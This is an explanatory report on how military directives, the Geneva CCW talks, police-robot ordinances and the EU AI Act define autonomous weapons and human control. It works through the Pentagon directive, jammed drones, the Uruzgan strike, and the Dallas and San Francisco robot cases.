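- An autonomous weapon, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon does the same, but its design lets an operator stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.
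- A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but the set of all tanks of one model does not. If an operator sends a weapon to attack any tank of that model it finds, the weapon is autonomous.

A semi-autonomous weapon can still be highly automated. Its software may find possible targets, identify them, rank them, choose the moment to fire and guide the weapon to its target, as long as an operator decides what to attack. The operator may do no more than click on one of five vehicles that the software has already labelled as enemy tanks. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 made a decision much like this.

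The directive treats the operator's location separately from the weapon's category. It defines a "remotely operated platform" as one that someone not on board actively controls. Such a platform may carry a weapon of any category, so the policy avoids the confusion that the word "unmanned" causes in aviation law.

Another problem is that the directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do but a semi-autonomous weapon by what people intend it to do, so some weapons fit both definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the American defence company Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole attack by themselves. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision to engage. The directive's approval rules depend mostly on how people intend to use a weapon, so an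 army that always requires an operator to make that decision can treat the Altius as semi-autonomous.

### Where drones, missiles and loitering munitions fit

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until a target is chosen, then dives into the target. In some models an operator chooses the target and in others software does, so a loitering munition may or may not be an autonomous weapon.

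| Weapon | How it finds its target | Place in the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone with a laser-guided missile | The crew chooses a target and keeps a laser on it | The drone is a remotely operated platform; the missile is manually guided, so the directive doesn't apply to it |
| Homing missile | A person chooses a target and the missile's sensor follows it | Semi-autonomous |
| Loitering munition with an operator who marks a vehicle | The operator chooses and the software steers the final dive | Semi-autonomous |
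| Loitering munition that searches for radars | It attacks a radar that nobody has individually chosen | Autonomous |

Israel's Harpy has been able to detect and destroy radars since the early 1990s, and Just Security calls it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

A homing missile counts as semi-autonomous only if its crew uses tactics that maximise the chance that its sensor, when it switches on, will detect only targets an operator has selected. This condition has little to do with the missile's technology. An anti-ship missile flying at 280 metres per second takes about six minutes to reach a warship 100 km away, and a ferry travelling at 20 knots covers 3.7 km in that time. If the ferry ends up where the warship was, the missile may home in on it, even though a person chose the warship. The missile's classification therefore depends partly on how well the crew knows the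 local shipping.

### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, once before formal development and again before the military puts it into service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. The reviewers check, among other things, the testing, the legal review, and whether the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended.

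Several kinds of weapon can skip this review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles.
- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, as a jammer does.

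Except for the one for semi-autonomous weapons, these exemptions cover only attacks on "materiel", meaning equipment, which can have people in it. A Patriot battery in automatic mode fits the exemption for defending bases, and both aircraft that Patriot units shot down by mistake in 2003 had crews.

The exemption for defending vehicles treats remote control and autonomy alike, which makes sense here. A gun that protects an empty boat from incoming missiles does the same job whether the boat has a remote pilot or steers itself.

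The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, manually guided munitions, or mines. It makes sense to exclude manually guided munitions, since a person directs them the whole way. Excluding mines is odder, but the Pentagon has had a separate landmine policy.

The directive determines who has to approve a weapon but doesn't ban any type. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the approval requirement in cases of urgent military need. Just Security infers from the text that the American military does not currently authorise fully autonomous weapons for attack, but notes that the Pentagon has never directly said so. This seems to me a weak reading of the rules, since they set out a way to get such a weapon approved and don't require anyone to announce the result.

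### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Commanders and operators of autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over their use. The U.S. Department of Defense doesn't define this phrase. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately flexible because the right level varies with the weapon and the situation.

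The standard does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander might send a munition to search 100 square kilometres for two hours and destroy any air-defence radar it finds. The commander has judged that the area contains enemy radars, that few civilians are near them and that two hours is short enough for this to stay true. Nobody looks at the particular radar before the munition hits it. If the commander knows the area well, this judgement may be better than one an operator could make in five seconds from a blurred picture.

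Some supporting requirements are more concrete. Operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions on and off. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the intended time and area, it must break off or get further input from an operator. If its link has failed, it can't get that input and must break off.

The directive also defines minimising failures, including the effects of jamming and lost communications, as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission. This does not mean avoiding all risk by "never engaging targets", so somebody still has to decide what level of unintended attacks is acceptable.

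### What jamming does to a piloted drone

The pilot of a small attack drone needs one radio link to receive video and another to send commands. A jammer near the target transmits noise on the command frequencies. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so if the pilot is 10 km from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 100 metres from it, the noise at the drone is 10,000 times as strong as the commands. The drone also has to descend to hit anything on the ground, and hills or houses may then block both links.

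The connection therefore tends to fail near the end of the flight, when steering matters most. Suppose a drone flying at 100 km/h loses its link 300 metres from a truck moving at 30 km/h. The truck travels 90 metres in the 11 seconds the drone needs to get there, so the drone misses if it holds its course.

With onboard terminal guidance, the pilot marks the truck on the screen while the link works. The drone's software then tracks the truck in the camera image and steers the drone into it. Just Security reports that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target in this way after losing their connection, though operators piloted them until the final dive.

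Ukraine used a more capable version of this idea in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, when its quadcopters attacked airfields deep inside Russia. Operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens. According to Just Security, the drones could then adjust their path after losing the radio signal, identify and prioritise targets with their cameras, and detonate on impact. If an operator chose a row of parked bombers and the software picked one of them, the attack would still be semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, because those particular aircraft are a specific group of targets.

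Russia's V2U, a loitering munition that it deployed in February 2025, can operate where jamming blocks radio control and can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, but that is one side's claim about the other's weapon. Even an accurate account of the software wouldn't show how often the V2U had chosen a target without an operator.

The same uncertainty surrounds an earlier case in Libya. In 2021 a UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that attacked retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes. A lost connection doesn't prove that the drones were fully autonomous, since an operator might have chosen the target before the link failed.

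### One flight, several categories

A single drone can pass through several kinds of control in its last minute:

| What happens | What it most resembles in the directive |
|---|---|
| The pilot steers by video | A manually guided munition, outside the directive |
| The pilot marks a truck, the link fails and the software follows the truck | A semi-autonomous weapon |
| The truck disappears behind smoke and the software attacks another vehicle | An autonomous weapon |

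Someone watching from the roadside would see one drone fly in and explode. The important change occurs when the software picks a new target. Until then, it is carrying out the pilot's choice.

The Pentagon classifies a whole weapon system by its intended modes of use, so a drone's category doesn't change in mid-air. If the designers intend the drone to look for another vehicle when it loses the truck it was following, it is autonomous before it takes off and needs senior approval, but if it does so because of a software error, it is a semi-autonomous weapon that has failed. The directive also requires a new review if later changes, such as an update, turn an existing weapon into an autonomous one.

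The 2012 version of the directive explicitly required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to make sure that a weapon that lost communications would not select new targets by itself. The 2023 version has no such sentence. The definitions lead to much the same result, but engineers could easily test the old rule by cutting the link and checking whether the weapon selected a new target.

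Terminal guidance also takes away the pilot's chance to change their mind. If a child runs up to the truck five seconds before impact, a pilot who has lost the link sees only a frozen picture and can't steer the drone into a field. Armies have accepted this limitation in homing missiles for decades, but small drones are cheap enough to use in far greater numbers, often close to houses.

A fibre-optic cable lets a drone resist jamming without giving software more to do. Both armies in Ukraine fly drones that unreel such a cable behind them, so the pilot keeps a clear picture and full control until impact. These drones seem to fall under the directive's exclusion for wire-guided munitions. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag on a tree, so it doesn't suit every attack. An army that can't use a cable has to choose between missing more often and letting software complete the attack.

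### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which required the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised version yet. The 2023 text is therefore still the one to use, and it is unclear which definitions, if any, will change.

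Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the memorandum a week later in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He quotes its aim of "eliminat[ing] unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and asks whether anyone had analysed the risks. He worries mainly that hasty testing could lead to attacks on American or allied troops or on local civilians. An enemy might provoke such an incident by deceiving the software, hoping that the host country would then close its bases to American forces.

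Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent this and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm. He wanted answers by 26 June. He also asked about software that only recommends targets, which is sensible given the Patriot shootings.

In July, Just Security criticized the directive's definitions. It supported keeping the directive but called for the Pentagon to clarify what a "specific target group" is. In its example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to look for cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for them one by one.

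At 30 km/h, a tank can travel 10 km in 20 minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere in an area of more than 300 square kilometres. The drones' software would have to identify which vehicles had belonged to the original formation, and tanks of the same model look much alike from the air. The software would then be selecting the targets, regardless of what the operator originally approved. A time limit on each approval would be a fairly simple fix, though it would need to be much shorter for tanks than for a bridge.

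Just Security also points out that the directive focuses on the weapon itself, while AI increasingly helps plan attacks long before anyone fires. A program that proposes 50 targets to a headquarters isn't obviously a weapon system. If an officer approves all 50 in ten minutes and ordinary guided bombs then destroy them, the attacks will count as semi-autonomous at most.

These definitions also matter outside the Pentagon. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in February and March, after the company refused to drop contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. If "fully autonomous" has the Pentagon's meaning, those safeguards would not stop a model from ranking targets for an operator to approve.

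Congress may settle some of this itself. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write the review process into law. It would require the military to record how a weapon selected its targets and to keep a database of failures and near misses. Weapons would also need fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. That requirement would be hard to meet in a drone that has lost its link, so lawmakers presumably need to specify what counts as safe when nobody can take over. The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon.

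### The Geneva definition

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also contains the older protocols on mines. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. A group of experts from the member governments met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting.

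The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Under the draft, a weapon is not excluded from this description just because a person has set the parameters for its targets.

The group changed the wording in its last week. Shortly before the group adopted its report, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how it understood the new version. An automatic United Nations transcript gives these as the main points:

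- The description depends on what a system is capable of, and not on its purpose or main function. The group had considered and rejected proposals to use those instead.
- If the people carrying out an attack have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, that differs from giving the system a class of targets to choose from.
- A system that chooses its targets from within a class is still autonomous.

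The example of a particular formation is very close to the Pentagon's, probably not by coincidence, but the emphasis on capability is different. An Altius that can carry out an attack alone would arguably count as autonomous on in den Bosch's account, even if an operator approves every shot, while the Pentagon could treat it as semi-autonomous.

A definition based on what a weapon can do is harder for an army to avoid by issuing a standing order, which it could quickly change. But such a definition also groups weapons that always wait for a person with weapons that never do. That matters less if the rules then differ according to how people use the weapon, as many of the Geneva provisions do. A drone that can do nothing without its pilot falls outside the definition whether it is based on capability or use.

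### What the experts kept and what they cut

The report is officially dated 4 September 2026. In den Bosch had proposed that evening to "stop the clock", and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) dates the end of the meeting to the early hours of 5 September. The report affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts weapons that can't comply. It is not a treaty and creates no new obligations.

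Human Rights Watch lists several late cuts to the report and blames Russia, the United States and others for them. The final text no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the report still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects. That requirement helps, but it is vaguer, because an engineer can more easily measure how often a drone attacks the wrong vehicle in 1,000 trials than whether its operators understand it.

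The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had wanted to keep the requirements for predictability and reliability and add others. In August, its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people. In wording that closely follows the mine treaty, it says no weapon should be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of a person. The ICRC doubts that software can reliably recognise a soldier who is wounded or surrendering.

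It also proposed limiting autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, because an army might use a civilian bus to carry troops in the morning and return it to ordinary passengers before the weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to become civilian in that time. The rule is practical because it doesn't depend on a working link or an alert operator. But it would also have ruled out much of what armies might want from such weapons, which helps explain why governments had removed it from earlier drafts.

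### Four readings of "control"

Governments could agree that humans must keep control partly because they mean different things by it. Türkiye stated for the record that "control" in the text should not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. In its reading, software may act within limits a person has authorised beforehand. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control was important, but that each state should decide the form and methods of that control, and that no new restrictions were necessary.

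Austria said that humans must always remain in control and warned against a patchwork of national interpretations. The central standard in the American directive uses the word "judgement" instead of "control".

These differences matter for the jammed drone. If control means being able to stop a weapon until it hits, terminal guidance without a link fails the test, and so do most homing missiles. If control means setting limits in advance, a V2U that searches a defined area for an hour could pass. The Russian position would let each army choose between these meanings, so agreeing on the word "control" would change very little.

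The December draft offered a workable middle position, with limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and a way to deactivate the weapon in time or have it disable itself. It also said that a weapon should not significantly change its own mission without human intervention. An inspector could check at least some of these limits without knowing what an operator was thinking.

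### The Review Conference

The member states met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, a day longer than planned, to decide what to do with the report. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that they gave the experts another two years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an international instrument, but did not agree to negotiate a treaty. The states will decide only afterwards whether the instrument should be binding.

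Accounts differ on who blocked a stronger result. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, names Russia, whereas Jurist and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) name both Russia and the United States. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was enough.

Most members wanted to go further, but the consensus rule prevented them from overruling the rest. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward". The new mandate is at least more specific than another general discussion, because it requires the experts to draft an instrument. For now, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, though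 the ordinary law of war still applies to them.

### Uruzgan, 2010: people at every step

An American airstrike in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province on 21 February 2010 is a strong counterexample to the assumption, common in arguments for human control, that people who watch a target carefully will recognise what they see. The US military's investigation, led by Major General Timothy McHale, describes a long series of human decisions and no autonomous ones.

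American special forces were on the ground with Afghan troops when aircrew noticed three vehicles several miles away. The crew of a Predator drone followed the vehicles for about three and a half hours from a base in Nevada. Analysts in Florida watched the same video and sent the crew written messages about what they saw. The crew radioed reports to the commander on the ground, who concluded that the vehicles were carrying fighters to attack his troops. Two helicopters with pilots on board then fired on the vehicles.

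The passengers were civilians, including women and children. The investigation put the death toll at up to 23. The helicopter crews stopped firing when they noticed what looked like women.

The analysts had mentioned possible children well before the strike, but later reports described adolescents, and the Predator crew played down signs that the group might not be hostile. The crew took the passengers' stop to pray as evidence that they were Taliban, and people interpreted the vehicles' turn away from the troops as an attempt to outflank them. McHale blamed the crew's "inaccurate and unprofessional reporting" and command posts that failed to give the ground commander the information and analysis he needed.

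The people involved in this mistake formed an early opinion and interpreted what they saw to fit it, and most of them relied on somebody else's description of the video. Latency can't explain the mistake, because a satellite delay of a second or two makes no difference to somebody who watches the same vehicles for three and a half hours. No computer misled the crew with a wrong label either, as one did in the Patriot shooting.

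The strike was only partly carried out by remote control, because the people who fired were in the helicopters. They were close enough to see the vehicles, but others had given them a settled description of the target before they arrived. Being there helped them notice the women, but only after the first missiles had hit.

This operation would not have counted as a problem under the Pentagon's definitions or the Geneva text, because people selected the target and fired. A direct line between the analysts and the ground commander, or an order to explain before firing why the passengers could not be civilians, might have done more good than any rule about autonomy. Both measures would be just as useful when a report of a hostile vehicle comes from software.

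## Police robots: Dallas and San Francisco

In 2016, Dallas police became the first American police force to kill someone with a robot, which they operated by remote control. When San Francisco's police asked in 2022 for permission to do the same in an emergency, headlines called their machines "killer robots", a name that campaigners use for weapons that choose their own targets. Some of the rules that states and cities have written or proposed cover both remote-controlled and autonomous machines. Others cover only one kind, which is not always the kind their supporters seem to have in mind.

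### The Dallas bomb

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson, an Army reservist, shot and killed five police officers during a protest in downtown Dallas. Police cornered him in a college building and tried to negotiate. They then killed him by using a robot to set off a pound of C4, a plastic explosive, near him, according to the Texas radio station KFYO.

David Brown, the police chief at the time, said he made the decision because negotiations had failed. FOX 2 Detroit's *No charges against Dallas police for killing July 7 ambush sniper* adds that senior commanders agreed. *Dallas Police Records on Robot Bomb*, a journalist's request for the police records (Silverman, 2016), identifies the robot as a Remotec Andros Mark V-A1. Bomb squads use machines like this to approach suspicious packages. An operator at a safe distance drives the robot and works its arm while watching through its cameras.

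In Dallas, the operator used the robot to drive a bomb towards a person. People, not the robot's software, selected the target and decided when to attack. Legally and practically, the bomb was more like a hand-detonated Claymore mine than an autonomous weapon.

The district attorney put the case to a grand jury, a panel of citizens who decide whether to bring criminal charges. CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges* reports that she said all police shootings have to go to a grand jury. In January 2018 she announced that the grand jury had declined to charge anyone. KERA News (2018) reports that the authorities withheld the transcripts of the negotiations, the ballistics reports and other evidence.

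Because officers controlled the robot remotely, a grand jury could review their decisions fairly easily. But its task was to decide on criminal charges, not whether police should use robots this way again. Without the transcripts, outsiders also can't judge whether more negotiation might have worked.

### San Francisco changes its mind

A California law of 2021, AB 481, requires police to get local approval for a policy on their military equipment, which includes robots. San Francisco's policy went through four versions:

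1. An early draft ruled out using robots for force "against any person", according to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco considers arming law enforcement robots* (2022).
2. At the police department's request, a later draft allowed deadly force when the risk to life was imminent and "outweighs any other force option available to SFPD". California Globe prints the passage.
3. On 29 November 2022 the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 for a tighter version. The risk still had to be imminent, and officers also had to be unable to subdue the threat by other force or by de-escalation.
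4. On 6 December, in the second vote that the policy needed, the supervisors banned the use of robots for deadly force and sent the issue back to a committee.

The second version compares a risk with a "force option", which makes it hard to apply. The third is clearer but has a loophole. The Robot Report, a trade publication, explains that officers could skip the alternatives if they concluded that they wouldn't work. Only a few high-ranking officers could authorise a killing, so the person at the controls would have carried out somebody else's decision, as in Dallas.

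In *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), Police Chief William Scott called robots "a last resort option". He argued that mass violence was becoming more common and that police needed a way to save lives if it happened in the city. One supporter quoted in StateScoop's *San Francisco supervisors approve police use of ‘killer robots’* envisioned using them only in a "virtually unimaginable emergency".

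Opponents doubted it would stay that rare. The digital rights group EFF warned of "mission creep", in which police gradually use equipment meant for extreme cases in ordinary ones, and cited military drones flying over protests. EFF also argued that courts often fail to enforce the requirement that danger be imminent. This objection was serious because the policy relied heavily on the word "imminent".

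The record on mission creep is mixed. Dallas police used a bomb-disposal robot as a weapon, but after San Francisco's first vote, the ACLU of Florida still described that as the only use of deadly force by robot in the United States.

Supervisor Gordon Mar, who switched sides before the second vote, had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent the policy would set for other cities, according to Police Magazine (2022). Some supervisors also felt the public had too little time to discuss the policy before the first vote.

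### How a bomb robot became a "killer robot"

San Francisco police called their machines "remote-controlled robots", but the headline of Har and Lauer (2022), *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*, used the campaigners' term. The headline of Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022) also described the robots as patrolling the streets. The draft policy limited robots to training, arrests, warrants, suspicious devices and various emergencies, and did not allow patrols.

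Fortune also reports warnings about the "militarization and automation of policing". "Militarization" is a fair description of a police robot carrying explosives, but "automation" isn't, because the policy didn't let software decide anything about force.

The term "killer robot" is accurate for a robot that kills people, and activists have good reason to prefer it to "last resort option". But it suggests that the main danger is a machine making its own decisions. A council that believes this could ban autonomous weapons and leave the Dallas method legal.

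### AB 481 and the drone that flies itself

Under AB 481, police can buy or use military equipment only after their elected governing body passes an ordinance adopting a policy for its use. The law itself doesn't ban any equipment, but according to the City of San Diego's *Assembly Bill (AB) 481*, the governing body reviews the ordinance every year and can refuse to renew its approval for a type of equipment. Police must also hold a public meeting within 30 days of releasing their annual report.

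Public.Law's *Government Code section 7070* lists "unmanned, remotely piloted, powered aerial or ground vehicles" as the first item of military equipment. This includes unarmed vehicles. LegiScan's *CA AB2014*, a bill from the 2023–24 session, would have narrowed the item to weaponized vehicles, a change that would have been unnecessary if the law already excluded unarmed ones.

It is less clear whether the item includes a drone that flies itself. Suppose a police drone responds to an emergency call by flying itself to the address and filming the street. If an officer is watching and can redirect it, that officer is arguably its remote pilot, as under European aviation law. If nobody can redirect it, the drone is unmanned and powered, but hardly "remotely piloted".

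A court could still read the phrase as describing what the drone is built for. AB 481 applies when police buy equipment, before anyone knows how they will fly it, so a drone with a manual mode should be covered even if officers rarely use that mode. The gap would then affect only drones that nobody can steer remotely. These are probably rare in policing today, but it would be perverse if police could avoid a public vote by buying them.

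The uncertainty over autonomous drones mainly concerns surveillance. An analysis by the California Senate Public Safety Committee notes that the law separately lists "weaponized aircraft, vessels, or vehicles of any kind", which covers an armed drone however it flies. LAPD's *Assembly Bill 481* lists the department's "Drone as First Responder" programme alongside its equipment reports, which suggests that the department treats the programme as covered. Adding "or autonomous" after "remotely piloted" in the law would remove the uncertainty.

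### State and city rules up to 2026

| Rule | Status | Type of control | Effect on police |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's policy | Ban adopted December 2022 | Written for remote-controlled robots | No deadly force by robot |
| California's AB 481 | In force | Remote piloting; any control if armed | Approval needed |
| Massachusetts bill H.5444 | Passed the House, May 2026 | Both | Banned, with exceptions |
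| New York State bill S3133 | In committee, January 2026 | Both | Exempt |
| Atlanta's H.A.L.T. Act | Before the council, October 2026 | Autonomy, as introduced | No purchases |

The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444* has the clearest definition. It covers any machine that can move or fly while the person operating or supervising it is somewhere else, whether the machine follows commands, reacts to its sensors or does both. A company couldn't avoid the definition by adding or removing manual controls. The bill would make it a crime to possess or operate such a machine with a weapon on it.

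Police could still use armed robots to deal with explosives, to destroy property when someone's life is in imminent danger, and for related training. None of these exceptions covers killing a gunman, so the Dallas operation would apparently have been illegal. It is less clear how the bill would apply if police placed a charge against a wall with a gunman behind it. Police would have to report each use of an armed robot, including its target and purpose. The bill doesn't require them to say whether a person or software was in control, though that would be an easy and useful requirement to add.

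The bill passed the House 155–1, but in July it was still with a Senate committee. The law firm Mintz wrote in *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026) that the bill would probably have to pass by the end of that month. On 30 November, Guariglia wrote in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (2026) that no laws protect Americans from armed police robots, which suggests that the bill had not become law. Guariglia's claim is a little too strong, since San Francisco has its ban and North Dakota has barred lethal weapons on police drones since 2015.

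New York's S3133 covers both remote-controlled and autonomous machines but exempts the police, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. A separate state bill, LegiList's *S 3049* (2025), targets the police and would also ban unarmed robots that might injure people or carry out surveillance. It too was in committee in January 2026. In New York City, two council members proposed a ban on armed police robots in 2021, and Human Rights Watch's *Don’t Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended the proposal as a model for other cities.

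Atlanta started from the opposite concern to San Francisco's. Council member Liliana Bakhtiari proposed the Human Authority over Lethal Technology (H.A.L.T.) Act after the Pentagon announced an autonomous warfare command. *‘Robots with guns’* (Abusaid, 2026) describes it as a ban on acquiring AI tools that can use lethal force "without human oversight". *Atlanta City Council halts 'robots with guns,' endorses Starbucks boycott* (Ritchie, 2026), which reports on the council's 19 October debate, describes the act as prohibiting armed robots.

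Bakhtiari promised that there would be no "robots with guns in Atlanta. Full stop." A ban on lethal force without human oversight wouldn't achieve that, because an officer who steers an armed robot and fires its gun is providing human oversight, as the police in Dallas were. Bakhtiari also says the act would ban drones that fire Tasers, according to WSB-TV's *As AI in policing grows more powerful, Atlanta leaders debate* (2026). That would depend on how the ordinance defines lethal force and oversight, since an officer might fly the drone and Tasers are meant not to kill.

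San Francisco's ban has a different gap, because it covers only deadly force. In June 2026 EFF called for rules against any bodily harm by police drones or robots. It cited a company that planned autumn trials in Georgia and Florida schools, with drones that can crash into an attacker or spray irritants. EFF objected that the demonstrations mostly used stationary mannequins. It also warned that the drones might hurt bystanders in a real attack, which is a danger whether a pilot or software is flying them.

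California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broader ban on armed robots in 2024. In his veto message, quoted in Putnam, *Calif. governor vetoes bill that would prohibit weaponized drones*, Newsom said police sometimes use "remotely operated robots to deploy less-lethal force" against armed people who have barricaded themselves in. Distinguishing remote control from autonomy might have helped lawmakers here. A ban that exempted less-lethal robots under an officer's direct control would have met much of Newsom's objection and still covered armed robots that act by themselves.

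### Does distance make force easier?

The best reason to put remote-controlled and autonomous police robots under the same rule is that neither requires an officer to face the person who gets hurt. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, describes the concern that police may use force more readily against a figure on a screen than against somebody in front of them. That could affect both an officer with a joystick and an officer who approves a target proposed by software. Even if the software decides alone, the commander puts no officer at risk by sending the robot, so it is an easier choice than sending in a team.

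Supporters of police robots reply that officers shoot too quickly because they are in danger. An officer in a doorway may have half a second to tell a phone from a gun, and could die by guessing wrong. A remote operator risks losing the robot rather than their own life, so they can wait and look again. Police can generally use deadly force to protect lives but not equipment, so a threat to the robot alone shouldn't justify killing anyone.

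A robot with a camera and a loudspeaker already lets officers keep their distance and take their time, so these benefits are a better argument for using robots than for arming them. In Dallas, the robot spared officers from approaching a man who had just killed five of their colleagues, but the police used it to end the standoff rather than to prolong negotiations. The Predator crew in the Uruzgan strike were also in no danger, but they still interpreted innocent behaviour as hostile.

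Neither side has much evidence about policing itself, and one killing in Dallas can't show whether distance makes officers more or less willing to use force. Police departments could compare how often sieges end in injury or death with and without a robot, but they would have to adjust for how dangerous each siege was, since they probably send robots to the most dangerous ones.

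## AI rules: required human oversight, and remote workers presented as AI

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) applies to software that has some autonomy, and it requires that people be able to oversee that software in high-risk uses. A robot that somebody steers entirely by joystick is probably outside the Act, even if it looks identical to one that steers itself. In separate cases, American authorities have accused two companies or their leaders of telling investors that software was doing work that people overseas were doing.

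### When a robot counts as an AI system

Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Systems with no autonomy appear to fall outside this definition. One of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, describes AI systems as having some independence from human involvement, and the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 exclude systems designed to work only under full manual control. The article itself sets no minimum level of autonomy, though, so a literal reader could argue that "varying" includes zero.

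The definition doesn't mention teleoperation, so applying it to robots takes some inference. Suppose a hospital uses a wheeled robot to carry medicines between wards:

| Version of the robot | AI system? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody in another building steers it by joystick | Probably not | The software only carries out commands |
| The same, but trained software spots people in its path and brakes | The braking software is | It infers from camera images when to act |
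| It finds its own way while a remote supervisor watches | Yes | Having a supervisor doesn't remove the software's autonomy |

A timer that stops the first robot when its link fails wouldn't change the answer, because the recital excludes systems that only follow rules people have written.

The definition depends on how a system is designed, not on who controls it at a given moment. The third robot is still an AI system when its supervisor takes over with a joystick to get it out of a lift. This means a robot doesn't change category whenever control passes between a person and software, but if it hits somebody, you can't tell from its category which of them was steering.

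The oversight duty covers only high-risk AI systems. Whether AI built into a product is high-risk depends partly on whether it is a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, explains that a safety function means preventing or reducing risks to people or property, as opposed to assisting the user or improving performance. Automatic braking clearly qualifies, while sharpening the operator's video probably doesn't. Steering assistance is harder to classify. The law firm Cooley reads the amendment as exempting assistance features whose failure wouldn't endanger anyone, but a feature that corrects the operator's steering could push the robot into a patient if it failed.

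### What the overseer must be able to do

The oversight duty is in Article 14. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended text, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people who do this must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour;
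- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

This list is fairly good because it covers understanding and correcting a system as well as stopping it. The words "in a safe state" also matter, since a machine that stops wherever it is may block a fire exit.

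The clause on automation bias is weaker. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe it as a duty on providers to enable awareness of the bias. But the mixed results of training in the cockpit experiments suggest that people who are aware of the bias don't always resist it. A provider could arguably satisfy this clause with a page in the manual, although the separate duty to let people detect faults should require more.

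The Act goes further for one use, identifying people at a distance by their face or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities. Article 14 has no such requirement for robots.

Article 14 sets no limit on link delay. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 75 cm during a half-second signal round trip, and farther while the overseer reacts. A remote stop button does not work if the link has failed.

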